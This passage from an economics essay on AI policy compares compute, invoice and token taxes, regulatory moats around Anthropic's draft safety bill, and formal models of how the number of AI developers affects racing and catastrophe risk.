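An invoice tax is worse for independent developers if it applies only when one company sells to another. An integrated company that uses its own compute makes no such sale, so it would owe nothing in the example, while the independent developer's bill would still include $100 million of tax.

Governments have made this mistake before with turnover taxes, which fall on the full value of every sale along a chain of production. Suppose the rate is 2 percent, a chip maker charges a cloud company $300 million, the cloud company charges a developer $1 billion, and the developer charges its customers $2 billion. The three sales produce $66 million in tax. A company that does all three jobs makes only the last sale and owes $40 million. West Germany had a turnover tax until 1968, when it changed to a value-added tax, which gives each company credit for the tax its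 suppliers charged.

The same problem could arise when developers sell through clouds. Anthropic made 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to EconoTimes. If a law treated each of these purchases as two sales, one from Anthropic to the cloud company and another from the cloud company to the customer, it would tax Claude twice, while Google could sell Gemini through its own cloud and pay the tax once.

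Lawmakers could tax self-supply by assigning it a value. A company that owes tax on a transfer price, which is the price one part of the company charges another, has a reason to set it low. Tax authorities usually look at what unrelated companies would have charged, but that is hard to establish here because suppliers partly own many of the largest customers. A cloud company that wanted $1 billion from a developer could charge $800 million for computing and take the other $200 million in shares, which would cut a 10 percent invoice tax by $20 million.

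Anthropic's contracts show how complicated the real price of compute can be. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash for chip rent, normally at 9 percent interest. Moving some of the charge from rent to interest would reduce a tax on rent. The public versions of the contracts also omit the chip prices.

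A tax per chip-hour avoids these valuations, but the rate has to depend on the chip's speed. If one chip does twice as much computing in an hour as another, the tax on that hour should be twice as high. Otherwise the tax would favour whoever has the newest hardware.

### Does separation already make computing too expensive?

Integration also avoids double marginalisation, an advantage unrelated to tax. If a cloud company and a developer are separate firms and both have market power, each adds its own margin.

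Suppose customers buy Q units of AI services when the price is 100 − Q, and each unit needs one unit of computing that costs 20 to supply. A monopoly that owns both the cloud and the AI developer charges 60 and earns 1,600. If the two are separate companies, the cloud charges the developer 60 and the developer charges customers 80. The cloud earns 800 and the developer earns 400. Customers pay more, and the two companies together earn 400 less than they would if they merged.

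A tax of 20 on each unit of computing reduces the gain from merging to 225, because it makes the whole business less profitable. A 10 percent tax on the cloud's invoice that exempts self-supply raises the gain to about 528, because merging also avoids the tax. A badly designed tax could therefore encourage cloud companies to buy the developers they now supply. The FTC staff found that at least some of the companies they studied had recognised this possibility.

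Large contracts probably make double marginalisation smaller than in the example. Once Anthropic has promised to pay for a fixed amount of computing, an extra query within that amount adds nothing to its bill, but a start-up that rents chips by the hour pays the cloud's margin on every hour it rents.

### Could an integrated company profit from the tax?

A company can benefit from a tax it pays if the tax raises its rivals' costs by more. Suppose three developers compete in a Cournot market with a price of 100 − Q. One owns the cloud, where a unit of computing costs 6, and rents computing to the other two for 10 a unit, the same ratio as the $600 million and $1 billion above. The owner adds the full tax to its rivals' bills.

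| Tax | Integrated company's cost per unit | Rivals' cost per unit | Its profit from AI | Its profit from the cloud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 650 | 172 | 822 |
| 10 percent of the invoice, own use valued at cost | 6.6 | 11 | 653 | 169 | 822 |
| 10 percent of the invoice, own use exempt | 6 | 11 | 676 | 168 | 844 |
| 1 per unit of computing | 7 | 11 | 638 | 170 | 808 |

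With three developers, the integrated company sells more AI only if the tax raises its rivals' costs by more than one and a half times as much as its own. The invoice tax raises them by slightly more than that, but the company loses about as much from renting out less computing as it gains from selling more AI. It clearly profits only when its own use is exempt from the tax. A tax on each unit of computing leaves it worse off, so it would have no reason to lobby for one on these grounds.

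An integrated company could also raise rents by more than the tax and blame the government, or keep scarce chips for its own models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs".

Competition among clouds limits this. Anthropic rents from several companies, and its software can divide work among chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI is also free to switch clouds. A developer can't avoid a tax by switching if every cloud pays it, but it can leave a cloud that charges too much on top of the tax.

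Long contracts also help, though some are easier to end than others. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until April 2036. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX could use that right to take computing away from Anthropic, which competes with xAI, but it would give up about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

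A cloud company's stake in a customer protects that customer less than it might seem. Amazon's contract caps its stake in Anthropic at 12 percent, according to Rijo, so Amazon would bear at most $12 million of a $100 million loss in Anthropic's value. Amazon has a stronger reason to keep Anthropic healthy in its rental income, which is at least $110 billion over ten years. Google's investment could add to the harm from a tax. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, so a tax that slowed Anthropic's growth might also leave Anthropic with less money for new chips.

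A newcomer may have none of these protections. It is more likely to rent from one cloud company, on a short contract, and to have no shares owned by that company. A tax on cloud invoices that exempts the compute companies supply to themselves would therefore be hardest on the developers least able to bargain over it.

### Should cloud companies collect the tax?

Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies collect a token tax for the government. A developer could cheat by under-reporting its tokens, particularly the hidden ones a model produces while reasoning, so they suggest checking in three stages:

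1. The cloud company estimates the number of tokens from its own records, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that also fails, outside auditors inspect how the model produces its answers.

They concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so for now every audit would need the third stage. They expect developers to resist that stage because it exposes their intellectual property.

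The proposal also gives cloud companies a conflict of interest. Google would audit Anthropic, which competes with Gemini and pays Google billions of dollars in rent. Google could learn from Anthropic's token records which products were selling, and as a supplier and shareholder it would have a reason to accept a low count. When the cloud company is also the developer, Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, which would then audit itself.

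The plan doesn't yet cover companies that run open models on their own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and ways to monitor the hardware directly. A tax collected only through cloud providers would give large companies another reason to buy their own chips, while small companies would keep renting and paying the tax.

Cloud companies are better placed to collect a tax on computing. They already record how much each customer uses and whether the work is training or answering queries, so they could report chip-hours without counting tokens. The law would need to require each data centre operator to report its own use in the same way, and an independent auditor would have to check those reports. The law would also need to bar the operator's AI division from seeing customers' records.

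If a levy applied only to the largest training runs, the tax authority would also have to add up the reports from all the cloud companies to tell whether a developer owed the tax. A developer can divide its training among several clouds, and each company would then see only a run below the threshold.

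## Do established companies gain from taxes and rules on AI risk?

A cloud company that lobbied to exempt its own chips from a compute tax would be seeking protection from its rivals. Some critics of AI regulation make the broader charge that the leading developers want safety rules because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't. The protection such rules give incumbents is called a regulatory moat.

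### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each firm in an industry while costing each customer a few dollars a year. So the firms hire lobbyists and fund campaigns, while most customers never hear about the rule.

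Stigler expected industries to ask for barriers to entry rather than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms until there is little left for each. For example, he wrote that the US agency that insures bank deposits had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent by choosing which new banks to insure.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how such rules win public support. Baptists backed bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't need to cooperate, and the Baptists could be sincere.

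AI fits this argument well. A handful of developers can organise more easily than millions of users. The rules are technical, and Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI talent, so officials may rely on the leading developers to tell them what is feasible. Catastrophes are also rare enough that a rule could keep newcomers out for years before anyone noticed that it wasn't making anybody safer.

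### From Altman's licence to the 10²⁵ threshold

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Three weeks later, the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so it stood to gain without such rules.

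David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, has made this charge against Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. In July 2026 he objected to calling Chinese open models tainted by intellectual property theft, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). American companies such as Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on one of those models, Kimi K2.5, and Sacks said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". This version of the charge is about whether newcomers can keep building on Chinese open models, one of their cheapest starting points, rather than about compliance costs.

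On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier models. Sacks attacked it the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the cutoff, and Sacks argued on November 30 that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

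He is right that the threshold is well below the frontier. At 10²⁵ operations, it falls between DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴, and GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. At V3's reported cost per operation, a training run at the threshold would cost about $15 million, which many start-ups can raise. But most AI start-ups don't train large models from scratch, so "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for now. It could become true if chips keep getting cheaper and nobody raises the threshold, or if the law counts the original developer's computing when a start-up adapts an open model.

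### What would the draft cost a newcomer?

Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

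Many safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

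If Bullock is right, an audit would be cheap for a newcomer too, so one of the costs that Sacks worries about would be small. The draft's security provisions, which Hashim praises, might be more expensive to meet, because protecting a model from theft can require specialised staff and equipment even if the developer has few customers.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied mainly to the complaint that the draft bill was too weak (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said that the draft put ideas Anthropic had already published into legislative language, that its harm thresholds came from California law, and that the company would revise the wording on state laws. He also accepted that the requirements for blocking a model shouldn't be so strict that the government never blocks one.

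Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspect Anthropic of putting its business first, but neither describes a barrier that keeps out competitors. Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it. A firm that wants weak enforcement against itself is acting in its own interest, but weak enforcement generally also makes it easier for rivals to enter the market.

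### Why incumbents may prefer a quota to a tax

Economists have long recommended taxing pollution, yet governments have more often limited it directly. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered an explanation in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975). A quota makes the product scarce and lets firms keep the gain from the higher price. A tax can make it equally scarce, but the government collects much of the gain.

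The earlier Cournot market shows the difference. Its four firms each produced 20 units and earned 400 before paying for training. Suppose the government wants to cut total output from 80 to 60. It can give each firm a quota of 15 units or charge a tax of 25 per unit, which leads each firm to choose 15.

| | Output per firm | Price above running cost | Each firm earns | Government collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
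| No policy | 20 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Quota of 15 per firm | 15 | 40 | 600 | 0 |
| Tax of 25 per unit | 15 | 40 | 225 | 1,500 |

Customers pay the same price under the quota and the tax. The quota raises each firm's earnings by half, because it makes the firms cut output together as a cartel would. It also shuts out any newcomer that can't get a quota. Under the tax, each firm earns too little to pay for its next model, which costs 400, so one would eventually exit the market.

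Buchanan and Tullock studied a competitive industry with many firms rather than four, but the political lesson is the same. Firms that must face either a quota or a tax will lobby for the quota. Customers would be better off under the tax if the government used the revenue to cut other taxes, but each has too little at stake to organise.

How the government hands out quotas matters as much as the choice between a quota and a tax. If it auctioned them, firms would pay most of their gain to the government. If it taxed output but returned the 1,500 in revenue equally to the four existing firms, each would get back 375 and earn 600 again.

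### Is a tax a weaker moat than a licence or a standard?

The closest AI equivalent of a quota would be a limited number of licences, or a cap on computing power for training that the government divided among developers according to past use. Either would give incumbents something valuable that newcomers would have to buy or do without. A tax on training gives nobody that advantage as long as every developer pays it and the government keeps the money.

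Unlike a quota, a safety standard lets any company that meets it enter the market. But the cost of meeting it often doesn't depend on the company's size. If compliance costs $3 million, it adds 20 percent to the cost of a $15 million training run and 0.6 percent to the cost of a $490 million run. A 10 percent levy adds the same share to both, though it might still stop a newcomer with a fixed budget.

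Taxes also leave officials less to decide. A licensing agency has to judge whether each applicant is safe enough, and an incumbent can tell the agency that a rival isn't. A tax office mostly has to count chip-hours. Faivre and Cen see the independence of tax administration as an advantage of taxes.

A tax can still become a strong barrier to entry if it is a flat fee, if it exempts existing models or the computing that cloud companies supply to themselves, or if the revenue goes back to established developers. Lobbyists could ask for any of these. Faivre and Cen list political capture as a limit of taxation. They also note that Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. That makes an AI tax easier to enact than most safety rules, with or without exemptions for incumbents.

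In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) writes that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval. Liability, like a corrective tax, charges companies for harm. It imposes no requirements before harm occurs, so it is a weak barrier to entry. But a start-up with few assets to lose would have less reason to be careful than a rich incumbent.

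### Evidence from cement and data protection

The best-known measurement of a barrier to entry created by regulation comes from the American cement industry. Stephen Ryan, in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), studied the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, which required new plants to go through stricter environmental certification. Cement is expensive to transport, so each region has only a few producers. Ryan modeled these regional markets and used firms' decisions to enter, expand and leave to estimate their costs before and after 1990.

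The main change was a large increase in the sunk cost of entry. Ryan estimated that this increase reduced the benefits to buyers and producers of cement by between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting any gain from cleaner air. In his model, existing firms gained from the amendments because they faced fewer new competitors, although compliance costs alone would suggest that those firms lost. The estimate relies on a comparison over time, so it could include the effects of other changes around 1990 that made plants harder to build.

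The amendments required permits and set standards rather than taxing each tonne of cement, and the important cost fell on new plants. Ryan's result is therefore a reason to worry about licences and about levies that exempt existing models, but it is much weaker evidence about a tax that old and new firms pay equally.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, put new duties on companies that handle personal data. Some compliance costs, such as legal advice and software redesign, are largely fixed, while others, such as answering people who ask for their data, grow with the number of users. Regulators can fine companies that violate the GDPR, but it isn't a tax.

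In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimate that GDPR reduced the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

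Those figures probably overstate what a similar rule would do to frontier AI. Many apps cost little to make and earn almost nothing, so a legal bill of a few thousand dollars can end them. The same bill would make no difference to a $490 million training run, but it could matter to a small company that adapts open models. The researchers also had no clean comparison group of unaffected apps, because developers anywhere had to comply if they had users in the EU.

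In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the companies that supplied more than 27,000 websites with advertising, analytics and other tools. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites cut the number of suppliers they used for EU visitors by 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative share. Most of the increase had faded by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers.

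In this case, website owners chose the suppliers. An owner who fears a fine for a supplier's conduct may feel safer with a well-known one, even if a small supplier follows the law perfectly. AI customers might behave the same way if the law made them responsible for the models they use. A start-up would then lose sales to established developers even if a government agency paid for all its safety testing.

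### Does lobbying show who would gain?

US technology companies lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it, and two of the largest then gained market share from it, at least for a while. Companies can misjudge a rule's effects, or dislike its costs more than they value the protection from competition. A company's support for a rule, or opposition to it, is therefore poor evidence of whether the rule would entrench that company.

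The AI companies have a mixed record on regulation. In the weeks after Altman asked the Senate to introduce licensing, Billy Perrigo reported in Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that OpenAI had pressed European officials to loosen the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from very large models. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

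SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened few newcomers and given incumbents little protection. The moat theory seems to predict that all four companies would have supported the bill, but their opposition doesn't show that they would oppose one that kept out more rivals.

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that mainly wanted to burden start-ups would have had little reason to support a law that mostly spares them.

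The EU's AI Act also exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they fall into the highest-risk class, and it sets lower maximum fines for small companies. Exemptions can be narrower than they look, however. The GDPR excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, but not if they handle personal data regularly, as most apps do.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that go well beyond the October draft. They include mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, a risk assessment for each new frontier model, and evaluators working inside each company (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training. These rules address some of the safety advocates' complaints but would add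 to the fixed costs that Sacks objects to.

Two of the proposals might help followers. One would limit how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry. The other could require a developer to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors, which would weaken the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra think could let a leader extend its lead. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, which would make imitation harder. Nobody has estimated whether the proposals together would help or hurt newcomers.

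### Could companies simply want common rules?

Amodei argues that self-regulation fails because a single company that doesn't go along with it can endanger the public. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Any company that waits alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and a law that made every company wait would reduce that risk.

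In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because common constraints "reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". He, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn make this argument with a model of companies racing to build advanced AI. If they are right, a company can ask for rules out of self-interest and still make the public safer.

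A cartel also relieves its members of pressure to compete, so both explanations predict that established companies will ask for rules that bind the whole industry. Their predictions differ on which developers those companies will want covered. A company that wants a moat should favour a low threshold and oppose exemptions for small developers, whereas a company that wants relief from a race should care mostly about rivals near the frontier and accept exemptions for everyone else. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits the second explanation, while the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft fits the first somewhat better. If Anthropic agreed to raise that threshold to 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, the moat explanation would be less plausible.

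A company's choice between equally strict policies would also be evidence of its motives. A company that wanted only to slow the race should be willing to accept a tax or auctioned permits, even though it would make more money from free permits. According to Faivre and Cen, Amodei has supported taxation as a way to redistribute AI's gains, and Altman has proposed a fund to share them. Neither has thereby endorsed a tax on dangerous training. Internal company documents that estimated a rule's effect on competitors would be better evidence than public statements.

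Researchers could test whether a rule keeps newcomers out by comparing how much money developers just above and just below its threshold raised before and after it took effect. They could also check whether training runs cluster just below the threshold. But so few companies train large models that one unusual start-up could change the result. Compliance costs would be easier to measure if the law required developers of every size to report their spending on audits, security and legal advice.

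## Do fewer developers race less recklessly?

A tax that kept newcomers out could still make people safer if the remaining developers raced less. In most economic models of AI races, developers take fewer risks when there are fewer of them. But the reason differs between models, and in one of them two rivals are worse for safety than five.

### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and many later papers build on this model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

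Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, faces two effects:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = es, so it gains ε × es/μ.
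2. It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, the probability is 50 percent with two teams and 75 percent with four. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by making its own victory dangerous.

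Enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear in the formula only as a product, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 run the same 50 percent risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and sharing technology as well as merging teams.

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the same example, this knowledge raises the risk with two teams from 50 to 67 percent. A team that knows it has a close rival has a reason to cut safety just enough to win.

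More teams are safer in one case. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones don't. If capability also matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a 3 percent risk of disaster for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

### What happens when a tax leaves the survivors poorer?

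Unlike the teams in that model, the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) have limited resources, which they must divide between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

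In their model, each firm expects to gain from building AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value of building it is negative even for the winner, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer on arrival below the critical size, but more dangerous above it. A likely reason is that a firm that expects a valuable prize will spend some of the extra money on protecting it, while a firm that expects a bad outcome whoever wins has less reason to do so.

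A tax can therefore raise or lower risk. Suppose four firms have 25 units of resources each. Merging the whole industry into three firms would give each about 33. A tax that drove one firm out and took some of the others' resources might leave three firms with 20 each. The drop to three firms lowers the risk. The loss of resources per firm lowers it further if three is above the critical size, but raises it if three is below. Nobody has measured the critical size for the real industry. Poorer firms would at least take longer to build AGI, leaving more time for safety research.

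Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government could support them by returning the tax revenue, but that would also protect them from newcomers.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show that a tax on computing can raise or lower risk even if no developer leaves. In their model, each developer divides its computing between performance and safety. Spending 1 percent more on safety improves safety by α percent, and spending 1 percent more on performance improves performance by β percent. But each 1 percent of extra performance makes the model θ percent less safe. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

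c^(α − θβ).

More expensive computing therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 20 percent risk of causing a disaster halves all its computing. If θ is 2, the risk falls to 15 percent, because the smaller model is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the risk rises to 23 percent, because doing less safety work adds more risk than the smaller model removes.

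### How fast would two, three or four developers go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding rivals. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all of them. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

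Let V be the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard if every developer waited. Now suppose that one of N equally matched developers considers waiting alone:

1. It is responsible for 1/N of the hazard, so waiting reduces the total by only V/N.
2. Its payoff arrives a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
3. It becomes less likely to win a commercial prize. A month's head start raises a developer's odds against each rival by about κ, so a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². If the prize makes up a share π of everything the developers stand to gain, this costs the developer κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff.

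It will wait only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. The first term is Nr instead of r because each developer bears the full loss from waiting but counts only 1/N of the safety gain. The second term is the reward for taking the prize from N − 1 rivals. Taking the prize benefits the winner but not the industry. A common rule that slowed every developer equally would not change anyone's odds of winning, so the industry would gain from waiting whenever V was at least r.

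In the main example, r is 0.25 percent a month and κ is 7.5 percent. The prize is worth three times each developer's other value, so π is 3/(3 + N). With three developers, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
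| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Five developers | 12.5 | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |

The result is the same with four developers as with five because, in both cases, developers spend all their computing on capability except the 5 percent that the model reserves for safety.

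These numbers come from illustrative inputs, so they don't estimate the real risk. The 75 percent is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their computing on capability, and chose κ to produce that result. The row for three developers is therefore mostly an assumption, and only the differences between the rows are findings.

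In the example, going from three developers to two reduces the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule reduces it by 69. Only a monopoly would reduce the risk as much as the common rule, because the hurdle is r when there is only one developer.

Gan also tried a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75. The hurdle for three developers then falls to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumption that developers spend half their computing on capability. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher because the model assumes a rapid takeoff.

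### Why does the number of developers matter in this model?

Most of the effect comes from the table's assumption that each of five developers is responsible for a fifth of the danger, which leads each to take less account of the harm it might do. The private gain from arriving a month earlier, r + κ(N − 1)π/N, hardly changes with the number of developers. It is 2.5 percent of a developer's expected payoff with two developers, 2.75 percent with three and 2.5 percent with five.

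If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard at a given speed, the hurdle is highest with three developers. It is about 7.5 percent with either two or five, so each developer races equally hard in both cases, but five produce two and a half times as much total hazard as two. Gan found that the overall risk still rose with each added developer, from one to five.

Taxes could slow this race without removing any developers. With three developers, a tax that took two-thirds of the winner's prize would lower π from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk from 75 to 49 percent. Removing one of the three developers would reduce the risk slightly less. In this model, the windfall tax that Faivre and Cen suggest would therefore give developers less reason to rush. It could also discourage investors, an effect the model leaves out.

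A charge on speed could in principle slow developers as much as the common rule. By Gan's formula, three developers would slow to the rule's pace if each were charged about 2.7 percent of its expected payoff for arriving a month earlier. At that pace, they would almost stop doing capability research.

Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less, because developers respond by racing harder. If each of three developers had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, they would put all the rest into capability, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

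One developer slowing down alone also reduces the risk by less than a common rule would. If one of the three developers slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut the share of their computing that they devote to capabilities from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

Restraint is more likely to spread when there are few rivals. In Gan's model with N developers, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each developer has apart from the prize, and to speed up if it is worth less. That multiple is 0 with two developers, 3 with three and 15 with five. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to doing so.

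The number of developers wouldn't matter if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would affect a frontier they all shared. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But real developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also includes only the danger of losing control, so it omits the risk that criminals would use the published research.

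### Could two rivals be the worst number?

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about adding rivals to a two-firm race. In the model, each of N developers decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive but also more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the loosest restrictions any developer chooses determine the risk for everyone.

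Suppose a catastrophe costs a developer 1 and winning the competition is worth v. Let a measure how strongly the contest favours the most powerful AI. If the risk rises evenly as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe is

1/(1 + N(N + v)/((N − 1)av)),

unless developers already have no restrictions left to remove. The table uses Polborn's example, in which v is 0.1.

| Developers | Risk when a = 3 | Risk when a = 30 |
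|---|---|---|
| Two | 6.7 percent | 42 percent |
| Three | 6.1 percent | 39 percent |
| Four | 5.2 percent | 35 percent |
| Five | 4.5 percent | 32 percent |

With N developers, one that makes its AI 1 percent stronger raises its chance of winning by a(N − 1)/N² percentage points. If a = 3, that is 0.75 points against one rival but only 0.48 against four, because a small improvement is less likely to beat all of them. A catastrophe would be just as bad for the developer, since dying is no less of a loss when more rivals die too. A lone developer would be safer than two, because it would have no rival to beat.

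In Gan's model, by contrast, a developer loses only its expected payoff in a catastrophe, and this payoff shrinks as more rivals share the market. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the people who run AI companies fear. More rivals leave each of them with less to lose if they mainly fear losing profits, but could make them more careful if they mainly fear for their lives. A tax that reduced the number of developers from four to three would lower the risk from 81 to 75 percent in Gan's table and raise it from 35 to 39 percent in the last column of Polborn's.

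Polborn's result describes only the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always another equilibrium, because a developer gains nothing by keeping its restrictions if everyone else has dropped theirs. The result also depends on v being at most 1, meaning nobody would accept an even gamble between winning and catastrophe.

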